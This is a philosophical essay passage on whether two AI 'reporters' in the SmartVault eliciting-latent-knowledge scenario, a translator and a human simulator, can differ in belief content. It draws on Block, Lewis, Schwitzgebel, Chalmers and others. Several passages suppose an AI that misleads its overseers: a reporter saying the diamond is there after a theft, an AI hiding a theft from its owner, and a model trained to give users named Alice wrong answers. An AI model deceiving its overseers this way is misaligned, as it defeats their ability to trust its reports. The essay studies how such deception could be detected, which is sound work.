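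The machine in the first premise holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. A large team goes through them and keeps those in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. You type C, and it looks for strings that begin with A, B and C. A longer list would handle a longer conversation. Block thinks the same method could in principle control a robot that acted like a person in every situation, because an intelligent being's senses could have limited resolution, so that only finitely many inputs were possible in a given time.

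For the second premise, Block relies mainly on our reaction to the machine, which he says has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. When we learn this, we stop thinking that he is a genius, although his moves are as good as ever. The basic problem is that the machine's processing is so elementary, not that it copies. Block adds that a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

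Psychologism doesn't require all thinkers to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to process information very differently from ours, and he would still call them intelligent.

If Block is right, a reporter that looks up its answers has no beliefs about diamonds or verdicts, although a translator that gives the same answers might. This would be a difference between having content and having none. It wouldn't show that a translator and a simulator differ in content, since neither merely looks up its answers.

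Block also describes a robot that is more like the simulator, because it contains a description of your psychological mechanisms. If somebody asked you who your favourite philosopher was, you would think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". The robot's computer deduces from the description that you would say this, and makes the robot say it. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and works from a manual. This person could produce the right answer without understanding the question. Block concludes that the robot seems to simulate your thoughts without thinking them, though he admits he has only sketched an argument for this.

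The same reasoning suggests that the simulator has no thoughts about the diamond, and at most has thoughts about what the judge would say. However, the simulator in the SmartVault runs inferences in a copy of the judge's Bayes net, rather than deducing her answers from a theory about her. In a note, Block says we are justified in denying intelligence to a device like the robot because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. The causal relations in a copy of the judge's net do mirror those among her mental states, at least to the extent that the net describes her accurately. By Block's standard, the simulator might therefore share the judge's beliefs about the diamond. If the judge is never wrong, those are the same beliefs we would attribute to the translator.

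### A body controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke gave a related example in *Sense and Content* (1983) called The Body, a human body without a brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, where Martians have stored a vast number of rules stating what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation. The Body therefore behaves exactly as a human would. Peacocke says that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". According to Cameron, Peacocke's reason is that neither The Body nor the computer has states related in the way common sense takes belief, experience, memory and intention to be related.

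Like Block's robot, The Body acts as well as talks, so an interpretationist can't dismiss the example by saying that behaviour includes more than answering questions. But the story's setting may influence our reaction. Byrne points out that we could shrink the computer and put it inside The Body's skull, and thinks this shouldn't change our verdict, which he finds debatable anyway. He adds that the Martians' intentions had better not matter, because otherwise an interpreter would first have to find out whether the Martians were thinkers or marionettes controlled from Venus, and then whether the Venusians were marionettes controlled from Pluto.

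### Could anyone build the machine?

Block estimates how long the list would be. English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that his opponent is making a claim about what intelligence is, so a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Cameron agrees that interpretationists shouldn't rely on the machine being impossible to build. Interpretationists say that our concept of thought doesn't depend on what goes on inside thinkers, and it would be odd if the concept depended on how much information matter can store.

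The size of the table still matters for real reporters. Anyone could build a table for a reporter whose input is ten yes-or-no facts. With 300 such facts, the table would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. We have little reason to attribute rich beliefs to the smaller reporter, whether or not it uses a table. If a system does enough that it is natural to say it has beliefs about diamonds and thieves, a table of its responses would be too large to build, so developers can be confident that the system isn't a table. This doesn't help them decide whether it is a translator or a simulator, because people could build either.

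### Who did the thinking?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine isn't intelligent but denies that its internal processes are the reason. According to Cameron, Ben-Yami compares the machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him. Christian has no poetic ability, and we can tell this by finding out where his lines come from. Similarly, an interpreter who knew how the programmers had prepared the machine would see that it had no intellectual capacity of its own, since it would have given silly answers if they had entered them.

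Cameron thinks the comparison fails. Cyrano hears what Roxane says and makes up replies on the spot, whereas the programmers finish their work before the conversation begins. Christian also knows that he is repeating someone else's words, but the machine needn't know where its replies come from. And every thinker depends on something that could have gone wrong, since a person whose brain had developed differently might have said silly things too.

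Dennett, whom Cameron quotes, thinks that the machine "does its thinking at a strange time". He imagines learning that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night inventing retorts to remarks people were likely to make, and says this wouldn't make us doubt that Wilde was an intelligent thinker. Cameron objects that Wilde, unlike the machine, invented his own retorts. But we can't attribute all the machine's apparent thoughts to the programmers either. If the machine looks out one morning and says that the sunrise is beautiful, no programmer had that thought about that sunrise.

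If the makers did the thinking, two identical tables could differ in content. Suppose one engineer makes a table of the translator's answers and another makes a table of the simulator's. The tables are identical because the two reporters agree on every input. But if a table inherits its content from whatever produced its answers, the first is about the diamond and the second is about the judge's verdict. Some interpretationists could accept this, because Lewis includes a system's whole physical history among the facts to interpret. But then the tables would differ in content because of their histories, not because of how they work or what they would do.

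### Accepting the verdict

Cameron herself, developing suggestions by William Child, holds that Block's machine and The Body are both thinkers, though strange ones. She thinks people who disagree may be imagining someone who deliberately looks up each reply, as an English speaker might use a phrase book to order dinner in Chinese. But the machine wouldn't be aware of searching its list, just as we aren't aware of most of what our brains do. She also notes that humans have a poor record of judging unfamiliar minds. If the machine's robot had made us laugh for years, and had sometimes been spiteful when we insulted it, we might feel differently.

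Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025) defends this kind of verdict more generally. Superficialism about belief is the view that what an entity believes depends entirely on readily observable, "superficial" facts about it, and not on deeper facts such as the structure of its brain. Schwitzgebel counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. He says that on their views, even a piece of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react exactly like a person who believes this.

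Schwitzgebel's own version includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is just to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she is outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in their head.

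He defends superficialism on three grounds:

- *Intuition.* Imagine an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that it believes they are hideous.
- *Usefulness.* We care what people believe because we care what they would do, feel and conclude. If we reserved "believe" for creatures with our architecture, and used "schmelieve" for others with the same dispositions, we would soon need a third word for what they had in common, and it would be more useful than the other two.
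- *Science.* Tying belief to human architecture would rule out believers of other kinds before anybody had investigated them.

Superficialism suggests that if a translator and a simulator respond identically to every input, they have the same beliefs. However, Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience as part of the surface. If both were conscious and had different experiences when they said "yes", they might differ in belief on his view. For cases where we don't know whether a system is conscious, he introduces the term "belief*", which depends only on behavioural dispositions and on cognitive dispositions that we can define in terms of behaviour. Two reporters that share all these dispositions would have the same beliefs*.

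Superficialists who accept that Block's machine is a thinker have to reject the strong intuition that it isn't. Saying that the translator and the simulator of a perfect judge believe the same things conflicts much less with intuition, because few people have a firm intuition about that case and both reporters process information in complicated ways. An interpretationist could even agree with Block about the machine, perhaps by adding a condition that excludes lookup tables, and still say these two reporters have the same beliefs.

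### Dispositions to learn

Two reporters can give the same output on every input and still differ in how they would learn. Learning matters to what people believe. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to draw new conclusions among those that make up a belief. For a language model to believe* something, its relevant dispositions must be fairly stable unless it receives contrary evidence.

Some learning consists of responses to inputs. If a language model reads new evidence during a conversation, that evidence is part of its input. Block's machine also takes account of everything you have typed so far. Further training, by contrast, changes a network's weights. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, and the same training can affect them differently.

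Here is a small example. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone, and let *r* do the same for a ruby. An output above 0.75 means "yes", an output below −0.75 means "no", and anything in between means "unsure". The first reporter has a separate weight for each jewel:

diamond output = a × d

ruby output = b × r

The second also has a weight *k* that affects both answers. We can think of *k* as how far the judge trusts the camera:

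diamond output = k × p × d

ruby output = k × q × r

All the weights start at 1, so both reporters output *d* and *r* on every input.

The developers now decide that the reporters should be less sure about the diamond. They train each of them on a single example in which the diamond is there and the target output is 0. The loss is half the square of the output, and training lowers each weight by half the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The slope is 1 for *a*, *k* and *p*, so each of these falls to 0.5. The other weights stay the same, because the example doesn't involve the ruby. With both jewels in place, the outputs are then:

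| | Diamond, before | Ruby, before | Diamond, after | Ruby, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 0.5 (unsure) | 1 (yes) |
| Shared weight | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 0.25 (unsure) | 0.5 (unsure) |

The second reporter has become unsure about the ruby, although nobody trained it on the ruby.

We would treat a similar difference between two people as evidence of what they had believed. Suppose two guards both say the diamond and the ruby are safe, and then learn that the camera misled them about the diamond. If only one of them starts to worry about the ruby, she was probably relying on the camera for both, while the other may have had some other reason to think the ruby was safe.

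The example doesn't show that the second reporter's answers were about a human verdict. A direct translator could also have a weight that affects both answers, so two translators could differ in this way. We might learn more by training both reporters on the labels of a new judge who mistakes good fakes for diamonds. A simulator with a separate component for the judge's habits might need only a few examples to predict the new judge's verdicts on fake rubies as well. A translator has no such component, and might learn only to answer "yes" for fake diamonds.

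It is also debatable whether these are the reporter's own dispositions. A person does her own learning, but a network with fixed weights changes only if somebody trains it. Cameron suggests that when we ask what a subject would do in other situations, we might exclude those that change her mental capacities, such as by augmenting her memory. Training a finished network may be more like augmenting a person's memory than giving her a lesson. The case for counting these dispositions is much stronger if the system keeps learning during use.

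Appealing to learning doesn't answer Block's argument either. A simple table doesn't learn as a person does, because correcting one row leaves the others unchanged. But if corrections arrive as inputs, a longer table can list the right response to every question after every possible series of corrections. An interpretationist who counts dispositions to learn can distinguish many reporters that give the same answers now, but can't distinguish a thinker from a table large enough to include the thinker's learning.

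### What would a developer lose?

If reporters that agree on every input do not differ in content, the owner of the vault may not care. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to give objective facts about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, rather than facts about the AI's aims or honesty. If the reporter reports that the camera isn't showing what is really happening, people can reject the plan without understanding anything else about the AI's mental state.

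This suggests that the developers could define their goal without mentioning content. A reporter would be good enough if its answers, understood as ordinary English, were true on every input it can receive. We can apply this definition without knowing what the reporter believes, because English speakers have already settled what "The diamond is there" means. A simulator of a perfect judge would meet the standard as well as a translator, and an owner who bought one instead of the other would never lose a diamond because of it. Schwitzgebel's point about usefulness also applies, since the owner cares about the reporter's beliefs only because they affect what it will tell him.

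The definition is less helpful to developers who don't yet know whether a reporter meets it. They can check only some of the inputs, so they would like to know what kind of reporter they have in order to predict its other answers. They may also want to train it further. The two reporters in the example met the standard equally well until the developers trained them on the diamond. After that, only one could still report on the ruby. A developer could extend the definition to cover the reporter's answers after any later training, but that would make it even harder to check.

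Some questions are about the AI itself. If the owner asks whether the AI raised the screen to hide a theft, the true answer depends on what the AI believed and wanted. Christiano and colleagues can set such questions aside, but an owner who suspects his security system of deceiving him may not want to.

Requiring true answers is also too strict, because the predictor doesn't know everything. Suppose its state includes an encrypted message in which the thieves say where they have hidden the diamond, and the predictor hasn't deciphered it. A translator that says it doesn't know where the diamond is has done its job. We could ask only for the best answer that anyone could calculate from the predictor's state, but that would still require the location, because someone with enough computing power could break the code. The developers want the reporter to pass on what the predictor has worked out.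 But saying that the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, though not where it is, attributes content to the predictor. So developers may be able to define their goal without deciding what the reporter's answers are about, but they will still need an account of what the predictor's states are about.

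## Can internal mechanisms count without giving up interpretationism?

Developers who want to know what the predictor's states are about will look inside the network. They will also look at how the reporter arrives at its answers, which may be all that distinguishes two reporters that agree on every input. An interpretationist who wants to use these findings faces a dilemma. If mechanism matters only because of the behaviour it produces, it can't make reporters that agree on every input differ in content. If it matters in its own right, mechanism seems to fix content without any role for interpretation.

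Suppose every theft leaves a faint flicker in the footage, and the predictor concludes from the flicker that the diamond is gone. A direct translator reports the predictor's conclusion. Instead of using that conclusion, a simulator imitates a judge who watches the footage and notices every flicker. The two reporters give the same answer whatever the camera records.

### Mechanism as evidence

The most cautious option is to treat mechanism as evidence of what a system would do. Suppose a reporter that simulates an ordinary person receives 500 numbers describing the footage and 500 describing the rest of the predictor's state. The developers find that every weight on the second 500 is zero. They can conclude, without staging a robbery, that if a thief made the footage look exactly as it does on a quiet day, the reporter would say "yes". Dennett can accept this, since opening an alarm clock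 is one way to learn when it will ring.

As Chalmers points out, this kind of evidence is much easier to get for an AI than for a person. It can also help distinguish a plan from a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. They think the model is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. If developers found that the wrong answers depended only on the name, they could predict that the model would give a wrong answer even to an Alice who had just typed the right one.

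The objection is that this makes mechanism irrelevant in the flicker case. If mechanism is only evidence of dispositions, the developers would learn nothing that bears on content by finding the same 500 zeros in the judge's simulator, because the zeros never change an answer. Yet it is natural to think they would learn something about what the simulator's answers mean, because the simulator doesn't use the predictor's conclusions about the diamond.

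A defender can reply that zeros like these would lead to wrong answers somewhere in nearly every real reporter. We therefore have good reason to treat them as a warning, and we may keep doing so even in an imaginary case where they cause no wrong answers. This reply accepts one side of the dilemma, and so accepts that the two reporters in the flicker case have the same content.

### Interpreting an inner state

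Lewis gives mechanism a larger role. *Reduction of Mind* (1994) starts from the common-sense theory of persons, which Lewis here calls folk psychology and which gives each mental state a typical causal role. For example, signs of a theft typically cause the belief that the diamond is gone, and this belief, together with a desire to get the diamond back, typically causes a call to the police. Since each role involves other mental states, Lewis defines them all together, using a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Beliefs and desires are whichever states jointly fill all these roles, or come close enough.

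We can then look for the states that fill those roles:

- The belief that the diamond is gone is the state that fills role R (from the analysis of our concept).
- State 17 of this system is the state that fills role R (from investigation).
- So in this system, the belief that the diamond is gone is state 17.

The analysis leaves open what kind of thing state 17 is. Lewis says it could be activity in a brain, the electrical state of a computer chip or even "the jangling of an enormous assemblage of beer cans".

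On this theory, an interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of the behaviour an inner state typically causes, whereas a behaviourist, as Lewis uses the word, looks for those that make the best sense of how the subject would behave. This lets Lewis recognise a resolute deceiver, who would behave in all circumstances as if his mental states were different from what they are. An interpreter who had only the deceiver's dispositions would have to attribute to him the mental states he pretends to have. Lewis can say that the deceiver believes the diamond is gone, because he is in the state that typically makes people call the police, even though nothing would make him call them.

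Two cases in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) show why Lewis needs the word "typically". A Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but it consists of the inflation of cavities in his feet. A madman is in the brain state that constitutes pain in other people, but in him it has quite different causes and effects. *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) explains that simpler theories wrongly imply that one of them isn't in pain: the madman, if pain is whatever plays the role of pain in the sufferer, or the Martian, if pain is one particular human brain state. Lewis's solution is that someone is in pain if he is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in his kind.

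Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, compares contents in Lewis's theory to the numbers we use to measure temperature. We assign the numbers so that relations among them match relations among temperatures, but a hot stone doesn't represent the number 90. Similarly, we assign contents to inner states to keep track of their causes and effects, which the states have whether or not we assign them contents.

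Elliott reconstructs one of the rules for assigning contents from Lewis's writings of 1983. Let P be a set of probabilities and U a set of basic desires. An inner state S counts as having the beliefs P and the desires U only if, for any evidence e,

1. receiving e takes the system from S to a state with beliefs P(· | e) and the same desires U, and
2. the new state causes whatever behaviour has the highest expected value according to those beliefs and desires.

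Lewis considered this badly oversimplified, since real people reason imperfectly and their basic desires change. But it shows how inner states can constrain one another's contents. Suppose the vault's AI starts out 90 per cent confident that the diamond is there. It then receives signs of tampering that have a 1 per cent chance of occurring if the diamond is there and a 50 per cent chance if it is gone. Its confidence should fall to

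(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15.

If the AI still says the diamond is there, we can't explain this by saying it is now 98 per cent sure, because its new state has to follow from its old one. We have to explain the answer by what the AI wants instead.

This assumes that the AI has received the signs of tampering as evidence. As with the robot that fetches the diamond for cleaning, we have more reason to think it has if the state that registers those signs affects more than the forecast footage.

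### Can reporters of different kinds differ in content?

Because Lewis interprets whole kinds, his theory can give different contents to reporters that agree on every input. Suppose a company sells a thousand simulators, each imitating a different person, and one of them imitates the judge who never misses a flicker. The state that makes these simulators say "yes" typically occurs when footage would convince somebody, whether or not the diamond is there. In translators, the state that produces "yes" typically occurs when the diamond is there. The human-verdict reading might therefore be the best interpretation of the simulators, and the world reading the best interpretation of the translators. The judge's simulator would then have the human-verdict content because of its kind, just as Lewis's defective calculator has the content that suits its kind.

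The theory doesn't guarantee this difference. An interpreter could also say that all the simulators have beliefs about the diamond, and that most of them are wrong when the people they imitate would be wrong. On that patched-world reading, the judge's simulator believes what the translator believes.

Critics object to letting other members of a kind affect what one member thinks or feels. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) describes someone in a state that plays the role of pain in most of the population but the role of hunger in him and perhaps a few others. On Lewis's account he is in pain. But if everybody else died, his state would seem to become hunger, though nothing inside him had changed. Likewise, the company might change what the judge's simulator believes by recalling the other 999.

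Lewis has a partial reply, because the kind he has in mind includes individuals as they might have been, and destroying the other simulators doesn't change what they would have done. He also admits that his theory is a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can occasionally lack its usual causes and effects and the intuition that whether Karl is in pain shouldn't depend on anybody else. He says he can't fully respect both. He allows exceptions as long as they are rare, which limits the kind's influence on any one member.

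*Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more radical worry. Exchanging the states of a single member doesn't change what is typical of a population, so a theory based on what is typical may leave each individual's mental states completely indeterminate. Suppose state A makes each of the thousand simulators say "yes" and state B makes it say "no". Define state A* as being in A, or, for simulator number 612 only, being in B. In 999 of the thousand simulators, A* has the typical effects of A. If A* is the belief that the diamond is there, then number 612 has this belief whenever it says "no".

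Lewis can answer this version by denying that A* is a state of the right sort. He argues that a highly disjunctive property can't cause anything. Meat cooks because somebody fries it, not because it has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. Likewise, A can make a simulator answer, and so can B, but A* can't. The example shows how much Lewis's theory relies on a prior distinction between real inner states and artificial ones, though *Of Mice and Madmen* doesn't conclude that we should reject functionalism.

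### From weights to attitudes

In Chalmers's *computational interpretation*, the interpreter knows a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its surroundings. From this she must work out its attitudes, including its goals, its judgements and its confidence in them. Chalmers imagines a "thought logging" system that would do this continuously. A chess program's log might record, in order, the goal of winning, the judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

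After an expert robbery, a log for the human simulator might read: "Judgement: the diamond is gone. Goal: say what a person would say. Action: answer 'yes'." A rival log might read: "Judgement: the diamond is there. Goal: tell the truth. Action: answer 'yes'." Both logs describe the same weights and activations, so we need principles that connect computational facts to contents to choose between them.

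Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most existing theories. According to *information principles*, a state represents whatever it carries information about, usually because the two occur together under relevant conditions. According to *use principles*, what a state represents depends on what it does, such as the actions it leads to. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind is enough alone. Information principles work well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas like democracy, while use principles often leave a lot indeterminate.

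The content that an information principle assigns to the reporters' states depends on which conditions are relevant. Suppose the labels were right in all 1,000 training cases. Then the state behind the human simulator's "yes" occurred whenever the diamond was there, and also whenever a person would have said it was. A theory based only on training conditions can't determine which of these the state represents. A theory based on the system's present surroundings can if expert thieves are now at work, because the simulator's state will still match the human verdict but not the presence of the diamond, while the translator's state will match the diamond. In the flicker case, neither version separates the judge's verdict from the presence of the diamond, because the two always coincide. A use principle doesn't help much either if the state only produces the word "yes".

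So an interpreter can know every fact about a network's mechanism and still be unable to choose between the readings. Chalmers has described a problem, and whether a solution is interpretationist depends on the principles it uses.

### Explaining the answers

An interpretationist can require more of an interpretation than accurate prediction. Chalmers argues that we could predict everything an AI does from its algorithm and still not know *why* it does it. When we say that the translator answered "no" because it believed that the diamond was gone, we seem to imply that something in the translator made a difference to its answer. If so, an interpretationist can reject an interpretation that predicts every answer but attributes states to the system that play no part in producing those answers.

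This requirement matters even for reporters that agree on every input. The translator in the flicker case uses the predictor's conclusion about where the diamond is, so the world reading explains its answers better than the claim that it is trying to match the judge. That claim would predict all the translator's answers correctly, but no step in the translator works out what the judge would conclude from the footage, so a belief about the judge's conclusion doesn't explain any of them.

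The simulator is harder to classify because it could work in two ways. A *theorising* simulator works out the judge's answers from a description of her, as Block's robot does, so something in it stands for her verdict and produces the answer. A *copying* simulator runs a copy of the judge's own net. One of its states corresponds to her belief that the diamond is there, and this state produces the "yes", but the simulator need not contain anything that stands for the judge or what she says. The human-verdict reading therefore explains the theorising simulator better, while the copying simulator may just have a belief about the diamond, based on the footage.

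This argument has a gap, because a causal explanation can identify which state produced an answer without establishing what the state is about. Someone who thinks the state in the copied net is about the judge's opinion can accept that it caused the "yes". The requirement excludes interpretations that correspond to nothing in the process, but an interpreter still has to compare those that remain.

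It may also exclude too much. People often explain behaviour by attitudes that don't seem to correspond to any particular inner state.

### Beliefs without a state of their own

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But no part of the program explicitly represented anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from how its other processes worked together.

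Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways in which this could happen:

- *Through the order of steps.* The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move is good enough. Its designer had the later stages of the game in mind, so it gives high scores to aggressive moves. Few of the lesser pieces can make such moves early on, so the queen soon comes out.
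- *Through its opponents.* The program has a poor method for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this until it can protect its knights only by moving its queen.
- *Through a rule it carries out.* The program contains the instruction to bring out the queen early, but it never represents this instruction to itself. It follows it much as a rubber band "follows" the rule of stretching when somebody pulls it.

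Cummins denies that a program of any of these kinds believes it should get its queen out early. He thinks a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's representation of where the pieces are could meet this standard, but an instruction it merely carries out can't.

An interpretationist can accept that these differences matter, because they affect what the programs would do. The program with the instruction would bring its queen out against anyone, but the one with the poor method for controlling the centre would leave its queen at home against weak opponents, so it is misleading to say that the second program wants the queen out. We would have more reason to credit a program with the attitude if it gave up a pawn to free its queen, or stopped bringing the queen out after losing it in fifty games. None of this requires finding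 a separate state for the belief.

Lewis also denies that each belief must have a state of its own. If someone writes a list of sentences about the vault, we can tear off the sentence "the diamond is east of the door". But if she draws a plan of the vault, any piece that shows this will also show roughly how far away the diamond is. Beliefs may be more like the plan. In that case, Lewis says, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and you have beliefs "the way you have the blues". We can still say that someone acted because he had beliefs according to which the diamond was east of the door, but we can't say that this one belief was a separate cause.

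Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, object that maps can't express many of the things we believe. It is hard to see, for instance, how a map could express the belief that some sugar would dissolve if you put it in your coffee. But Lewis doesn't need beliefs to be like maps in every respect. He also mentions holograms and neural networks, in which information can be spread out even more widely. On his view, the whole system of beliefs has content and causes behaviour, whether or not it divides into parts that do.

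An interpreter who requires a causal explanation should therefore ask for a difference in the system's total state, not a separate state for every belief. This weakens the argument about the copying simulator, since we can't reject the human-verdict reading just because no single state stands for the verdict. We can reject it on Cummins's stricter standard, because the policy of saying what the judge would say is only a procedure the simulator carries out. The state in the copied net is a better candidate for a belief, and it would be a belief about the diamond, since the simulator can use it to answer further questions, such as whether the pedestal is empty.

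### Interpreting the parts

We can interpret a reporter's parts, rather than the whole reporter, and treat their responses to changes inside the system as their behaviour. Suppose two museums issue identical statements about their diamonds for years, but one press officer asks the curator while the other works out from visitors' photographs what the public would conclude. We could tell the two officers apart by how each would react if the curator's report and the photographs disagreed, even if this never happened.

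We can do the same with the reporters in the flicker case. If we change the predictor's conclusion from "there" to "gone" by hand and leave the footage alone, the translator will answer "no" and the simulator will answer "yes". If we are interpreting the whole AI, we have changed one of its inner states in a way that no footage could. If we are interpreting the reporter alone, the altered conclusion is an unusual input, and the two reporters never agreed on every possible input. But even reporters that always agreed would contain parts we could test separately.

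If an intervention changes only one reporter's conclusion, that shows that the reporters rely on different sources, but not that their answers differ in content. Similarly, two guards may both believe that the diamond is safe, one because a colleague told her and the other because he watched the footage. Interfering with the colleague's message would change only the first guard's mind, but both guards have beliefs about the diamond.

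Another intervention, altering the part of a theorising simulator that describes the judge, might reveal more. If we made this part describe her as drunk, the simulator would change its answer, although nothing had happened to the diamond or the footage. It would also be natural to interpret this part as about the judge if it helped to predict when she would go home or what she would say about a painting. The translator has no such part. A copying simulator may have a variable for how much to trust the camera, but anyone who forms beliefs by watching a screen has one too.

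The main objection is that most parts of a network do too little for us to interpret them. Like Dennett's simple thermostat, a component with one input and one output could be about almost anything. If we keep dividing the system, we will end up attributing beliefs to single numbers. Dennett's standard limits how far we can divide it, because we should attribute beliefs to a part only if doing so helps us predict how it would behave in a wide range of situations. The predictor and a detailed model of a judge could both meet this standard, but a single weight couldn't.

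A critic may also object that a system doesn't necessarily believe what its parts represent. A part of your brain may register the exact angle between your eyes without you having any belief about it. So after interpreting the parts, the interpreter has to find an account of the whole system that also makes sense of how they work together. If a part describes the judge and always determines the answer, the human-verdict reading fits the whole better than it would without that part.

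The table shows what each approach implies for the translator and two simulators. The simulator of an ordinary person gives the same reports as the translator on the cases seen, and the simulator of the flicker judge does so on every input.

| How mechanism counts | Translator | Simulator of an ordinary person | Simulator of the flicker judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence of dispositions | World reading | Patched world reading or human-verdict reading | Same content as the translator |
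| As an inner state with a typical causal role | World reading | Depends on what the state typically does in its kind | Can differ from the translator if most of its kind make mistakes |
| As a cause that explains the answers | World reading | Human-verdict reading if it works out the answer from a description of people | Can differ from the translator on the same condition |
| As the behaviour of parts | World reading | Human-verdict reading if an important part is about people's judgements | Can differ from the translator on the same condition |

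### When has interpretationism been given up?

All but the first of these approaches allow reporters that agree on every input to differ in content. A critic can therefore turn to the other side of the dilemma and object that mechanism now determines content.

A theory that counts internal mechanisms is still interpretationist if it assigns content by finding the whole set of attitudes that fits best overall, rather than by giving each state a content separately through some other relation. Suppose that state 17 occurred in training whenever a diamond was present, but that everything the system does would make much better sense if the state were about the weight on the pedestal. A theory on which the state is still about diamonds, because of the training link alone, is not interpretationist. An interpretationist theory can treat that link as one consideration among others, and can include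 any number of other facts about mechanism, as long as its assignment would change when a different one made better sense of the whole.

Lewis's theory passes this test. In his summary, which Margolis and Laurence quote, "the contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires", and standards of rationality determine its content on the basis of its typical causal role. He contrasts this with the view of an imaginary opponent, Strawman, who thinks that we have sentences in our heads, that each word refers to whatever it has the right causal connection with, and that a sentence's content comes from its words. On Strawman's view, a word would keep its referent even if assigning it a different one made the thinker more reasonable.

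Some would say that Lewis was never an interpretationist. Elliott calls the label a myth if it means that Karl's beliefs consist in his patterns of behaviour, and notes that Lewis later described his own 1974 paper as "too behaviouristic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, however, says that his account of content builds on Davidson's interpretationism. Elliott thinks the question depends on the vague word "interpretationism", and accepts that Lewis qualifies if it covers any theory on which standards of rationality help determine what belief and desire are. The test gives the same result without requiring content to depend on behaviour alone.

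Margolis and Laurence argue that folk psychology's emphasis on rationality could show at most that a state must meet rational standards to count as, for example, a belief that the diamond is gone. It wouldn't follow that those standards give the state its content. A causal connection with diamonds might do that, and rational standards might then determine whether the state was a belief. Lewis leaves less of a gap between rational standards and content, because he treats contents as labels for causal roles, as numbers are labels for temperatures. Someone who thinks a state's content is a further fact about it, which its role merely reflects, has already rejected Lewis's starting point.

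Chalmers's project is compatible with interpretationism if the interpreter treats information and use as evidence for the best overall set of goals and judgements, but not if she applies an information principle to each state separately. The same condition applies to interpreting a network's parts. A developer who labels each component by whatever it responds to isn't doing what Davidson or Lewis had in mind, unless she is prepared to change the labels to make better sense of the whole network.

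As Chalmers describes it, Robert Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) combines teleosemantics for perception with interpretationism for thought. According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its function, which it gets from evolution or learning. A state of the visual system might represent edges because its function is to respond to edges. These perceptual representations settle what evidence an agent's senses give her. Her beliefs and desires are then the ones that make her most rational, given that evidence and what she is disposed to do.

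The lower layer fails the test because a visual state that has the function of responding to edges represents edges, even if another assignment would make the agent more reasonable. The upper layer passes, since Williams assigns beliefs and desires together and by overall fit. Lewis's treatment of perception is closer to interpretationism. He says that a state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is "a good candidate" for the experience of seeing something round, and he lets the other principles help settle whether it is that experience. But Williams can give up interpretationism about perception and still keep the main part of it, because the view Davidson and Dennett defended is mainly about belief, desire and meaning.

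His theory also avoids an awkwardness in Lewis's. An interpreter can't say what it would be rational to believe until she knows what the evidence is, and in the bubble puzzle much depends on whether Karl's evidence is a star or only a pattern of light. If the lower layer determines that his evidence is a star, the interpreter can start from there.

Functions are less helpful with the reporter's answers. Training preserved the state behind "yes" because it led to answers that matched the labels. If the labels were all correct, the state matched the diamond's presence and the human verdict equally well, so we can describe its function as responding to either. But the predictor's states may have clearer functions. If training kept a state because it responded to tampering and so improved the forecasts, a teleosemantic theory could count the tampering as part of the whole AI's evidence. In the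 upper layer, the AI could then no longer rationally believe that the diamond was there. If it said "yes" after an expert robbery, it would have to be lying or answering a question about what a person would say.

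## Do experiments on model internals tell the two reporters apart?

Researchers can use mechanism as evidence about content, or as part of what fixes content, only if they can find states inside a real network that deserve to count as beliefs. This is hard because a network's activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer, come without labels. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

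- *Accuracy.* What we read from the state should mostly be true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
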